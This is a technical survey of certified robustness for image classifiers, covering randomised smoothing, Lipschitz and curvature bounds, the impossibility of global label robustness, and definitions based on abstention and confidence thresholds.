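Penalising curvature during training makes the network more nearly linear around its inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, observed that adversarial training also does this, greatly reducing the curvature of the training loss as a function of the input. They then penalised this curvature directly and obtained robustness on a par with adversarial training. Their theoretical argument supports a link between low curvature and robustness, but it gives no certificate because it approximates the loss as locally quadratic without bounding the approximation error.

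Adversarially trained networks often become less robust on new images as training continues. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevented this in experiments. Unlike both of these approaches, Singla and Feizi's penalty reduces a proven bound on the curvature, and that bound is then used to compute the certificate.

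Low curvature alone does not guarantee a large robust radius. A linear classifier has M = 0, but its radius is still tiny if the margin is small compared with the gradient. Rescaling the logits changes both M and L but leaves the radius the same. When M is small relative to the margin and the gradient, g/‖∇g‖ is a good approximation to the true radius. The experiments do not fully separate the effect of reducing M from that of reducing L, because the curvature bounds contain products of weight norms, and reducing these products also tends to reduce L.

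### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier, averaged over noise, to avoid having to bound a large network. It starts from a base classifier N, which can be any function from inputs to classes. The averaged classifier assigns to x the class that N is most likely to give to x + e, where each coordinate of the noise e is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level.

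Let p be the probability that N assigns the most likely class to x + e. (This is a probability over the noise, unlike a softmax value.) With two classes, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the averaged classifier keeps its label within the l2 radius

σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) = 2.326 and the radius is 1.163. With more classes, the radius is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most likely classes. Lecuyer and colleagues had proved the first guarantee of this type with tools from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues had improved it, but both gave smaller radii. If we know only p about N, we cannot guarantee a larger radius, because a linear classifier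 attains this one exactly.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, give a short proof that connects this radius to Lipschitz constants. Take σ = 1 first, and let p(x) be the probability of class A at x:

1. Moving x in a direction u of length 1 shifts the whole cloud of noisy inputs. Differentiating the Gaussian density shows that p changes at the rate E[q(x + e)·⟨e, u⟩], where E is the average over the noise and q is 1 where N returns A and 0 elsewhere.
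2. For a given p, this rate is largest when N returns A exactly where ⟨e, u⟩ ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p). In any other arrangement, one could exchange a part of A's region with a low ⟨e, u⟩ for an equally probable part with a higher one, which would keep p the same and increase the rate.
3. The maximum rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard Gaussian density. By the chain rule, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes at the rate of p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which is therefore at most 1.
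4. For noise of level σ, measuring distances in units of σ gives a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

The averaged classifier returns A when p > 0.5, which is equivalent to Φ⁻¹(p) > 0, so Φ⁻¹(p) acts as a margin. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/σ, so the first-order certificate g/L becomes σ·Φ⁻¹(p). The proof does not assume that N is continuous, so the guarantee applies even if the base classifier has jumps.

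Applying Φ⁻¹ makes a large difference to the radius when predictions are confident. Salman and colleagues also show that p itself has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, but for σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 this gives a radius of only 0.31. Because q lies between 0 and 1, we can halve the constant, but this raises the radius only to 0.61.

Averaging also produces the second kind of smoothness, since Singla and Feizi prove that it bounds the curvature.

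### The averaged classifier and the sampling test

The certificate applies only to the averaged classifier, so a system that runs the base network once, without noise, does not have this guarantee. In the example network with σ = 0.5, noise moves a into class B with probability 0.133, so p = 0.867 and the certified radius is 0.555, which is larger than the network's own radius of 0.5. At (0.46, 0), which is 0.54 away from a, the network returns B but the averaged classifier returns A. *Position* (2025), a paper on certificates and model security, likewise describes the certificate as belonging to the smoothed classifier.

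More noise can increase the certified radius and also make the prediction wrong. With σ = 5, most noisy copies of the origin fall in class A, because class B occupies only about a quarter of the plane at that scale. The averaged classifier therefore assigns the origin to A with a certified radius of about 2.5, although the network assigns it to B with a margin of 1.

For a real network, nobody can compute p exactly, so the certificate relies on a statistical test:

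1. Classify a few noisy copies of x, such as 100, and choose the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify many new noisy copies, such as 10,000, and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound for p, which exceeds the true p with a probability of at most α, such as 0.001.
4. If the lower bound is above 0.5, use it in place of p in σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

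If the candidate appears 9,900 times, the lower bound is about 0.9865, and the radius for σ = 0.5 falls from 1.163 to 1.11. If it appears all 10,000 times, the lower bound is still only 0.9993, so no certified radius can exceed about 3.2σ with these settings.

The confidence level describes the risk of an unlucky sample. With α = 0.001, up to one certificate in a thousand may be invalid on average. A valid certificate covers every change within its radius, whereas the share of noisy inputs that keep their label is only an average. The guarantee applies to the exact averaged classifier, so a program that estimates its answer from samples can still abstain at a certified input if p is close to 0.5.

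### How the radius depends on dimension

The formula σ·Φ⁻¹(p) does not contain the number of input coordinates d, but converting an l2 certificate to l∞ divides its radius by √d, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) points out. The radius of 1.163 becomes 0.021 for a CIFAR-10 image, or about 5 steps of an 8-bit pixel. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, it becomes 0.003, which is less than one step.

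Replacing Gaussian noise with another kind does not solve this problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a large class of distributions with independent coordinates, the largest certifiable lp radius shrinks with the input dimension d at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p > 2. For l∞, this is 1/√d, the same rate as for Gaussian noise. Uniform noise in an l1 or l∞ ball does worse.

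For l2 and Gaussian noise, the upper limit on the certified radius quoted in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) is about 5σ in every dimension, so it shrinks as d grows only if σ shrinks. The paper gives the limit as 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a share p of the noise, and concludes that the certified radius diminishes as d grows. But Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel.

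The certified radius shrinks if the noise level σ has to shrink. Suppose a class occupies a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions. For an input at the centre, σ must be below about 1/28 for half the noisy copies to stay in the class, and 10,000 samples then certify a radius of at most 0.11. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also finds that the maximum certified radius falls as the dimension increases in an example with a bounded decision region. Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic about photographs because higher-resolution images remain recognisable under stronger noise. Both arguments can be right, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry similar information, unlike the coordinates of a point in the ball.

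### Results in 2025 and 2026

Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images and certified 49% of ImageNet images at an l2 radius of 0.5. Salman and colleagues raised this to 56% by training on adversarial examples for the averaged classifier. Training on adversarial examples for the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates.

Later methods remove the noise before classifying. In diffusion denoised smoothing, which Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2022, an image-generating model cleans each noisy copy in one step and a standard classifier labels the result. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as N. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that denoising errors make images less like those the classifier was trained on. They therefore searched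 for noise that causes especially harmful errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images certified with the correct label.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned classifier | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

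An l2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change 1,000 colour values by 8 steps each. The last row comes from only 100 images, so its standard error is about 4 to 5 points, and part of its lead over the second row may be due to chance. No single classifier achieves all the results in a row, because larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy at small radii. In the last row, accuracy without any perturbation is 79% for the classifier used at radii 0.5 and 1.0 and 68% for the one used at 2.0 and 3.0.

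Choosing σ separately for each input would ease this trade-off, but the proof compares x and x′ under the same noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that σ may vary as long as it is constant throughout the certified region around each input, and reports strong results at both small and large radii.

Networks with a proven Lipschitz constant are the main alternative to smoothing for l2. Their certificates need no sampling and hold with certainty. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales these networks to between one and two billion parameters and reports gains of up to 8% in certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet at radius 1. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current best approaches for l2, and says that converting Gaussian l2 certificates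 can give state-of-the-art results for l∞, despite the factor of √d.

The highest recent figures are for the l1 norm. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 3, where the best earlier method in its comparison reached 29.2%. The method saves time by passing the noise through a locally linearised model and replacing the output distribution with a simpler one. Both steps are approximations, so the radii are certificates only if a proven bound covers the error. Otherwise they are estimates, like CLEVER scores, and such a large improvement is a reason to check them with strong attacks.

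## Why a label cannot be stable around every input

Local label robustness concerns one input. The most direct way to make it global is to require it of all inputs in a domain D, with one radius δ > 0:

for all x and x′ in D, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, then N(x′) = N(x).

If D is connected, which roughly means it is all one piece, only a constant classifier satisfies this definition. The plane is connected, and so is the set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

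### The proof

Suppose two inputs in D have different labels and the straight line between them lies in D, as it always does when D is a box. We can divide the line into equal steps no longer than δ. By the definition, the label cannot change in any step, so both inputs have the same label, which contradicts the assumption.

The same proof works if only a curved path connects the two inputs, because a continuous path with two endpoints is uniformly continuous, so we can divide it into finitely many steps of length at most δ. Some connected sets do not contain a path between every two points. For these, let S be the set of inputs reachable from x in finitely many steps of at most δ within D. Any input in D within δ of a point in S also belongs to S, so if S were not all of D, a gap would separate it from the rest. A connected set has no such gap, so S is all of D and every input has the same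 label as x.

In steps of 0.1 from a = (1, 0) to (−1, 0), the example network assigns class A down to (0.6, 0) and class B from (0.5, 0) onwards. The inputs (0.6, 0) and (0.5, 0) therefore violate the definition for δ = 0.1. For δ = 0.001, the inputs (0.501, 0) and (0.5, 0) violate it.

The proof doesn't depend on how anyone trained the network, or even on N being a network. It also applies to a classifier that is right everywhere, because the true class has to change somewhere too. It does need four premises:

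- The inputs are real-valued and the domain is connected.
- At least two classes occur.
- The classifier assigns a class to every input and never abstains.
- The definition covers every input in the domain, including inputs that would never occur in practice.

Letting the radius vary from input to input does not make the label stable around every input. Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, call a classification robust at a point if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of that point, however small. If a classifier were robust at every input, each class would occupy an open set, but a connected domain cannot be divided into two or more non-empty, disjoint open sets. In the example network, r* is zero on the decision boundary and positive everywhere else.

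### Izza and Marques-Silva's propositions

Izza and Marques-Silva state the impossibility for any non-constant classifier with real-valued features. Their proof follows the line from an input of one class to an input of another and picks a point z where the label changes. Such a point exists because one can take the supremum of the distances up to which the label stays the same. Every ball around z contains inputs with different labels, so z has no positive safe radius. This result is slightly stronger than the step argument's, because the same z fails for every δ. Leino and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that local robustness cannot hold at every point, but they immediately moved on to a definition with abstention.

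The example that Izza and Marques-Silva use has a single feature and five training points. The points 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. A standard software package fitted a linear classifier that returns class 1 when

0.93198992·x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0.

The label changes at x = 0.69459, and all five training points are on the correct side. The training point 0.7 is closest to the boundary, with a radius of 0.0054. At 0.69459 the radius is zero, because that input belongs to class 1 and every smaller input belongs to class 0.

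The two small numbers have different causes. The radius of 0.0054 comes from this particular fit. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) proves that no classifier that fits a finite set of points can give all of them a radius above half the smallest distance between two differently labelled points. It also proves that a nearest-neighbour classifier reaches this limit. Here the smallest such distance is 0.3, so a boundary at 0.55 would give every training point a radius of at least 0.15, about 28 times the current 0.0054. But the radius at 0.55 would then be zero, so a better fit can move the unstable input away from the data but cannot remove it.

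### Discrete inputs

With discrete inputs, the result depends on whether δ allows any change. Izza and Marques-Silva first consider categorical features under the l0 measure. For δ < 1, no feature can change, so every classifier is trivially robust. For δ ≥ 1, any input can be turned into any other by changing one feature at a time. If the two inputs have different labels, the label must change at one of these steps. This argument assumes that all combinations of feature values are possible inputs.

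When inputs are real values rounded to a grid, only a constant classifier can also be globally label robust if δ is at least the grid step. For example, an 8-bit image has pixel values in steps of 1/255. At an l∞ radius of 1/255, all pixels can move by one step at once, so at most 255 such moves turn any image into any other. Global label robustness requires the label to stay the same after each move, so every image must have the same label. At any smaller radius, the ball around an image contains no other image.

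In their 2025 conference paper, published by SciTePress, Izza and Marques-Silva also searched for violations in five image networks. They gave Marabou two copies of each network and searched for two inputs within δ of each other with different classes. Marabou found such pairs for the three fully connected networks at l∞ radii of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.001, taking less than two seconds for two of the networks and between 29 and 51 seconds for the third. On the two convolutional networks, the search timed out after one hour at a radius of 0.1.

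The theorem guarantees that a violation exists, so the answer is known even for those timeouts. A bisection search can also find a violation without a verifier. It starts with two images that have different labels and classifies the image halfway between them. The midpoint's label differs from that of at least one of the two, so the search keeps that pair and repeats. Two images are at most 1 apart in l∞, so ten halvings bring the distance below 0.001 for any architecture.

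### Whether robustness can be certified

Izza and Marques-Silva draw two further conclusions, both more doubtful than the theorem. The first is that nobody can certify the robustness of a non-constant classifier. They called attempts to do so "necessarily futile" in 2023, then weakened this to "can be ineffective" in the SciTePress paper.

Izza and Marques-Silva take their definition of certification from Cohen and colleagues, who call a classifier certifiably robust if "for any input x, one can easily obtain a guarantee" that the prediction is constant within some set around x. They formalise this as the global definition above, with one δ for all inputs. Under this formalisation, the theorem rules out certification.

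However, the original sentence requires only "some set around x", and the rest of the paper by Cohen and colleagues shows that the set's size can depend on x. Their certified radius depends on how often the noisy copies of x receive the same class. They also allow a conservative method to leave an input uncertified, and they describe a two-class linear classifier as "already certifiable", with the distance to the boundary as the radius. By this standard, the one-feature classifier is certifiable, with radius |x − 0.69459| at each x.

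Even so, Izza and Marques-Silva have found a flaw in the wording. At the input 0.69459 the radius is zero, and no set that extends in both directions from this input has a constant label. The phrase "for any input" is correct only if the guarantee may be empty at some inputs. A certificate is better described as a function R(x) ≥ 0 with a proof that the label does not change at distances from x below R(x). Every classifier has such a function, because R can be zero everywhere, but a certificate is more useful when R is larger at the inputs that matter.

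### Whether local verdicts are wrong

Izza and Marques-Silva's second conclusion, about verification practice, is that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so". They apply this particularly to VNN-COMP, where many benchmarks use images from existing datasets and test whether the label is constant in a ball around each one. According to them, results that report networks as robust are necessarily incorrect.

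The theorem that some input has no safe radius does not contradict a local verdict that one particular input has a given safe radius. In the paper's example, the label is constant within 0.005 of the training point 0.7, because the whole interval from 0.695 to 0.705 is above the boundary. A verifier that confirms this is correct, even though the input 0.69459 has no safe radius.

Ladner and colleagues define a competition instance as one network, one property and one time limit, for example a digit classifier with one input image and one radius. Tools earn points for each instance separately, and no verdict covers a network as a whole. The conclusion would follow if "locally robust" meant robust at every input, but the competition does not use the term that way.

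The worry is still justified, because results at sampled inputs don't prove robustness at other inputs. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) proves that a classifier can satisfy a robustness condition on every pair in an observed sequence of inputs and still violate it elsewhere. The proof changes the classifier's outputs at two nearby inputs outside the sequence, which leaves every observation unchanged.

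A local certificate covers every input in its ball, but in high dimensions the ball rarely contains the next input the system will receive. A new image lies in the l∞ ball of radius 0.1 around an MNIST image only if the two differ by at most 0.1 at each of the 784 pixels. If 95% of test images have a certificate, that figure estimates the share of new images from the same source that could be certified. A guarantee for a particular new image requires running the verifier on that image. Izza and Marques-Silva rightly object to presenting such a percentage as a proof about the network.

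### Admitting only inputs near the data

Dropping any one of the four premises can make the definition satisfiable. Without the premise of two classes, a classifier that always gives the same label satisfies it. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives the example of a dataset with 95% dogs and 5% cats, where always answering "dog" is stable around every input and 95% accurate. The theorem also does not apply if the network may abstain, if small output changes are allowed, or if stability is required only for confident predictions.

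One can instead keep the definition and restrict the domain D to realistic inputs. Suppose D then falls into several pieces. A classifier satisfies the definition exactly when it gives the same label to any two inputs connected by a chain of inputs in D, each within δ of the next. A correct classifier therefore satisfies it if every gap between classes is wider than δ. Usually, though, only x has to be realistic, and x′ can be anywhere in the ball. The gaps then have to be wider than 2δ, because otherwise an input halfway between two classes could need both labels, as in the proof by Leino and colleagues.

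Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured these gaps in four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes. The table gives l∞ distances for each dataset. The third column shows the smallest distance between two training images of different classes, and the fourth shows the smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class.

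| Dataset | Common attack radius | Training to training | Test to training | Half the third column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

Every separation is more than twice the common radius, but only after some cleaning of the datasets. SVHN contains one duplicated image with conflicting labels and one very noisy image, and Yang and colleagues removed three of its 73,257 training examples. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

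They then prove that separation is enough for a robust and accurate classifier to exist. Suppose that inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart. For each class i, let f_i(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input of that class, divided by r, and let the classifier pick the class with the smallest f_i. The proof has three steps:

1. At an input x of class y, f_y is 0 and every other f_i is at least 2.
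2. A distance to a set changes by at most the distance moved, so within r of x each f_i changes by at most 1.
3. Throughout the ball, f_y is therefore at most 1 and every other f_i is at least 1, so y still has the smallest value.

The last step allows a tie if two classes are exactly 2r apart, because the midpoint between their closest inputs is then at distance r from both. No classifier can give that midpoint both labels, so the theorem holds for every radius below r, or at radius r if the classes are more than 2r apart.

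For the five training points of the one-feature example, this construction puts the boundary at 0.55. The label is still unstable there, so the construction does not contradict the impossibility theorem, but 0.55 is not one of the inputs where the label has to be stable.

It is less certain that this theorem applies to real images, because it requires all possible inputs of different classes to be separated, while the table describes finite samples. Any finite sample has a positive separation unless it contains identical inputs with different labels, even if the classes touch. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it, and in all four datasets this distance is lower among the training images than between test and training images, which form fewer pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the difference and argue that very similar images of different classes must be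 rare, since the test sets contain none. This supports high robust accuracy on those test sets, but not stability at every realistic input.

Even when a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any dataset size, there is a family of data distributions on which every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% on average. Yet each distribution has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and an accurate classifier is easy to learn. The family is artificial, so the theorem does not show that this happens with photographs. However, Yang and colleagues found that the most robust training methods they tested performed much worse on test images than on training images. Dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, narrowed the difference for two of the methods.

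### Inputs outside the region

The region near the data is a tiny part of the input space. The l∞ balls of radius 0.1 around all 70,000 MNIST images together fill less than 10⁻⁵⁴³ of the space of 784-pixel images. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data is concentrated in a small volume, apart from cases like a classifier that labels every input "dog". *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) adds that the classes must also be separated. No classifier can be robust on two classes that overlap in the same tiny region, even though both are concentrated.

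Most of the excluded volume is noise that no camera would produce, so its size is a poor measure of the risk. Unusual but possible inputs are a more serious problem. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, report that a draft of the ISO/IEC standard on formal methods ties robustness to a domain of possible inputs, which depends on the network's environment. If the environment changes, for instance because of a new camera or unfamiliar weather, the network can receive inputs outside the original domain, which the guarantee does not cover. Izza and Marques-Silva object on similar grounds to relying on an input distribution, because it has to be inferred from a negligible fraction of the input space and inputs that are unlikely under it can still occur.

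In the one-feature example, suppose the boundary is at 0.55 and D contains the inputs up to 0.4 and from 0.7 upwards. Every input in D has a radius of at least 0.15. If a faulty sensor reports 0.551, the classifier returns class 1, just as it would for 0.9, with no sign that lowering the input by 0.002 would change the answer.

The system could check whether each input belongs to D before it uses the label. This check is also a classifier, defined on the whole connected input space, with the two outputs "inside" and "outside". By the same theorem, at some inputs an arbitrarily small change alters its output. The check is still useful because, if the gap between the classes is wide enough, a small change can turn a label into a rejection but not into another label.

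## Global definitions that can be satisfied, and how they are checked

On a connected domain, only a constant classifier can keep its label stable around every input. A non-constant classifier can still satisfy a global definition that limits how much the scores change, lets the network abstain, or requires only confident predictions to be stable. These definitions are much harder to verify than a local property because both of the inputs being compared can vary.

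### Output robustness over a region

In 2017, Katz and colleagues extended local output robustness to a whole region D of inputs. With radius δ and tolerance ε, the definition is:

for all x and x′ in D, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, then |F_k(x′) − F_k(x)| ≤ ε for every class k.

Unlike the local version, this definition also lets x vary. Every network with a Lipschitz constant L satisfies it with ε = Lδ, so any ReLU network satisfies it for some ε. The example network has L = 2 in the l∞ norm, so for δ = 0.1 it satisfies the definition on the whole plane with ε = 0.2.

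Labels can still change near the decision boundary. At (0.55, 0), the score f is 1.1 and the class is A. At (0.45, 0), which is 0.1 away, f is 0.9 and the class is B. The change in f is exactly 0.2, so this pair does not violate the definition.

If D is convex, the definition also limits the change between inputs that are far apart. Let n be ‖y − x‖/δ, rounded up. Then

|F_k(y) − F_k(x)| ≤ n·ε.

To prove this, we divide the straight line from x to y into n = ⌈‖y − x‖/δ⌉ equal steps, each of length at most δ. The points all lie in D because D is convex, so each step changes F_k by at most ε, and the total change is at most n·ε. Since n is less than ‖y − x‖/δ + 1, the total change is at most (ε/δ)·‖y − x‖ + ε. Over long distances, the network therefore behaves almost as if it had a Lipschitz constant of ε/δ, although it can be arbitrarily steep within a single step.

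Going from a = (1, 0) to the origin takes ten steps of 0.1, so f can change by at most 2, and it does fall from 2 to 0. Going from a to (−1, 0) takes twenty steps, which raises the bound to 4, but f still changes by only 2.

The bound can fail if D is not convex. If D consists of two boxes with a gap wider than δ between them, no two inputs within δ of each other lie in different boxes, so the definition does not limit how much the outputs differ between the boxes. If D is connected but curved, one can instead count the steps along a path inside D.

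Step counting also shows that ε can be too small. The closest two MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart in l∞, so eight steps of at most 0.1 connect them. If a network classifies both correctly with a margin of m, the difference between the two classes' logits must change by at least 2m over the eight steps. Each step can change it by at most 2ε, so ε must be at least m/8.

Whether output robustness is the right property depends on how a system uses the output. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that it does not express what people want from a classifier, which is that the class stays the same. It is more suitable for a controller. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar surroundings should lead to similar control actions.

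### Networks that can abstain

Leino and colleagues keep the requirement on labels but add an output ⊥, by which the network declines to assign a class. They define a relation between outputs, written c₁ ≐ c₂ here, which holds if c₁ = c₂ or if at least one of the two is ⊥. A network N is globally robust with radius δ if

for all x and x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, then N(x) ≐ N(x′).

Any two regions with different classes must therefore be more than δ apart, with ⊥ in between. The proof that labels cannot be stable everywhere no longer works, because it uses the transitivity of equality to conclude that if each step keeps the label, the first and last labels are equal. The relation ≐ is not transitive, since A ≐ ⊥ and ⊥ ≐ B hold but A ≐ B does not, so a path can lead from class A through ⊥ to class B.

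An ordinary classifier can be turned into one of this kind by adding a logit for ⊥. Let j be the class that the original network predicts at x, and let L_i be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of logit i. For a chosen radius r, the additional logit is

F_⊥(x) = the maximum of F_i(x) + (L_i + L_j)·r over all classes i ≠ j.

F_⊥(x) is the highest logit any rival class could reach within distance r, plus the most the predicted class's logit could fall. The extended network N_r returns the predicted class j if F_j(x) > F_⊥(x), and ⊥ otherwise.

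Theorem 1 states that if N_r(x) is not ⊥, then it equals the original prediction, and the original network is label robust at x with radius r. The first part follows from the construction, and the second from the multi-class Lipschitz certificate, because N_r returns a class instead of ⊥ only if F_j(x) − F_i(x) > (L_i + L_j)·r for every class i other than the predicted class j. The proof also holds with local or pairwise Lipschitz constants.

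Theorem 2 states that the network built for half the radius, N_{δ/2}, is globally robust with radius δ. If it assigned two different classes to inputs x and x′ at most δ apart, their midpoint would be within δ/2 of both, and by Theorem 1 the original network would have to assign both classes to the midpoint, which is impossible.

Half the radius is enough because the guarantee at x covers half the distance between x and x′, and the guarantee at x′ covers the other half. Building the network for the full radius δ would also satisfy the definition, but it would keep the classes more than 2δ apart and make the network abstain more often than necessary.

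In the example network, the logit of A has a Lipschitz constant of 2 in l∞ and the logit of B is constant, so N_r abstains exactly where |g| ≤ 2r. For δ = 0.1, r is 0.05, and the network abstains from 0.45 to 0.55 on the horizontal axis. With r = 0.1, it abstains from 0.4 to 0.6 on that axis, and also at b = (0.2, 1), where g = 0.2. With r = 0.04, it assigns (0.545, 0) to A and (0.455, 0) to B. These points are only 0.09 apart, so the network does not satisfy the definition for δ = 0.1.

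The proof of Theorem 2 uses Lipschitz constants only through Theorem 1, so any sound local verifier can replace them. A system can run the verifier on each new input with radius δ/2, return the class if the verifier finds a proof, and return ⊥ if it fails or runs out of time. Leino and colleagues describe this alternative but reject it because most verifiers are far slower than the network.

A network that always abstains satisfies the definition for every δ, so accuracy must be measured too, usually as the share of test inputs that receive the correct class rather than ⊥. During training, Leino and colleagues treat ⊥ as an output that is never correct, so the ordinary loss already penalises abstaining. They obtained better results with a two-term loss, in which one term measures the original network's errors and the other measures how far the extended network's output distribution departs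 from the original network's.

The 2021 MNIST network has 62.8% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.58. By Theorem 2, it keeps different classes more than 3.16 apart over the entire input space.

The definition does not prevent a small change to the input from making the network abstain. With r = 0.05, the example network assigns (0.551, 0) to class A, but lowering the first coordinate by 0.001 makes it abstain. Abstaining does little harm if a person then takes over, but it could be serious in a system that has to act immediately.

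### Stability for confident predictions

A different approach leaves the network as it is and exempts uncertain predictions from the requirement. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by the margin. For a class c, let C_c(x) be the logit of c minus the largest other logit. Their definition covers any perturbation T(x, θ) with parameters θ in a range I. With τ for the confidence threshold, which they call δ, a network is globally robust for class c if

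for all x and all θ in I, if C_c(x) ≥ τ, then N(T(x, θ)) = N(x).

They then look for the smallest τ at which this holds, just as the maximal radius is the largest δ at which a local property holds. Each class has its own smallest τ. A targeted version forbids only changes into one particular class. For example, a designer might accept a perturbed image of a dog being classified as a cat, but not as a truck.

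Over the real numbers, the smallest threshold may not exist. In the example network, where l∞ changes of up to 0.1 are allowed, the input (0.6, 0) has a margin of 0.2 and can be changed to (0.5, 0), which belongs to class B. Class A is therefore not robust at τ = 0.2 but is robust at every larger τ. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen avoid this problem by adding the smallest number the computer can represent.

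Athavale and colleagues use a strict inequality, so 0.2 itself works. They compare two definitions. Let conf(x) be the confidence of the prediction at x.

- Asymmetric: for all x and x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ and conf(x) > τ, then N(x′) = N(x).
- Symmetric: for all x and x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ, then N(x′) = N(x).

In their example, a network classifies an image as a dog with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy as a cat with 60%. At a threshold of 80%, the asymmetric version counts this as a violation. The symmetric version does not, because a system that rejects predictions below 80% would never act on the cat prediction.

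For the example network, with |g| as the confidence and δ = 0.1 in l∞, g changes by at most 0.2 within distance δ. A prediction with |g| > 0.2 therefore cannot change class, so τ = 0.2 is enough for the asymmetric version. The pair (0.6, 0) and (0.5, 0) violates that version for any smaller τ. A violation of the symmetric version requires g > τ at one input and g < −τ at the other, a difference of more than 2τ, so τ = 0.1 is enough. The pair (0.55, 0) and (0.45, 0), with g = 0.1 and g = −0.1, violates the symmetric version for any smaller τ. If L bounds the rate of change of every difference between two logits, the same argument gives margin thresholds of Lδ for the asymmetric version and Lδ/2 for the symmetric version.

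Athavale and colleagues measure confidence by the softmax value instead. With two classes, a margin of 0.2 corresponds to a softmax value of about 0.55 and a margin of 0.1 to about 0.525.

The asymmetric version implies the symmetric one at the same τ and at every higher τ, because the symmetric version applies the same condition to fewer pairs. The converse is false, as Athavale and colleagues show with a network that has a single input x and two logits, x and 0. The softmax value of the predicted class exceeds 0.75 when |x| > ln 3, or about 1.10. Confident predictions of different classes are therefore at least about 2.2 apart, so the symmetric version holds for δ = 1.5 and τ = 0.75. The asymmetric version fails because the network confidently assigns 1.1 to one class but assigns −0.4, which is 1.5 away, to the other.

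### How confidence and abstention are related

The symmetric version is the abstention definition applied to a network that rejects uncertain inputs. Let N_τ(x) be N(x) if conf(x) > τ, and ⊥ otherwise. The relation N_τ(x) ≐ N_τ(x′) fails only if both inputs have confidence above τ and their classes differ, which is the same condition that violates the symmetric version. In the example network with δ = 0.1, setting τ = 0.1 produces the same abstention strip, |g| ≤ 0.1, as the construction by Leino and colleagues.

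The asymmetric version is closer to local robustness, because it requires every input with confidence above τ to be label robust with radius δ. Confidence above τ therefore serves as a certificate. On a convex domain, the asymmetric version at radius δ/2 implies the symmetric version at radius δ with the same τ. This follows from the midpoint argument again, since two confident inputs within δ of each other must both share their class with the midpoint. This is why the symmetric threshold in the example is half the asymmetric one.

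A system that acts on a single reading and ignores confidence afterwards needs the asymmetric version. The symmetric version is sufficient only if the system rejects every prediction with confidence at or below τ. The symmetric version also holds trivially, for every δ, if the network is only ever confident about one class, such as "dog", because no two confident inputs then have different classes.

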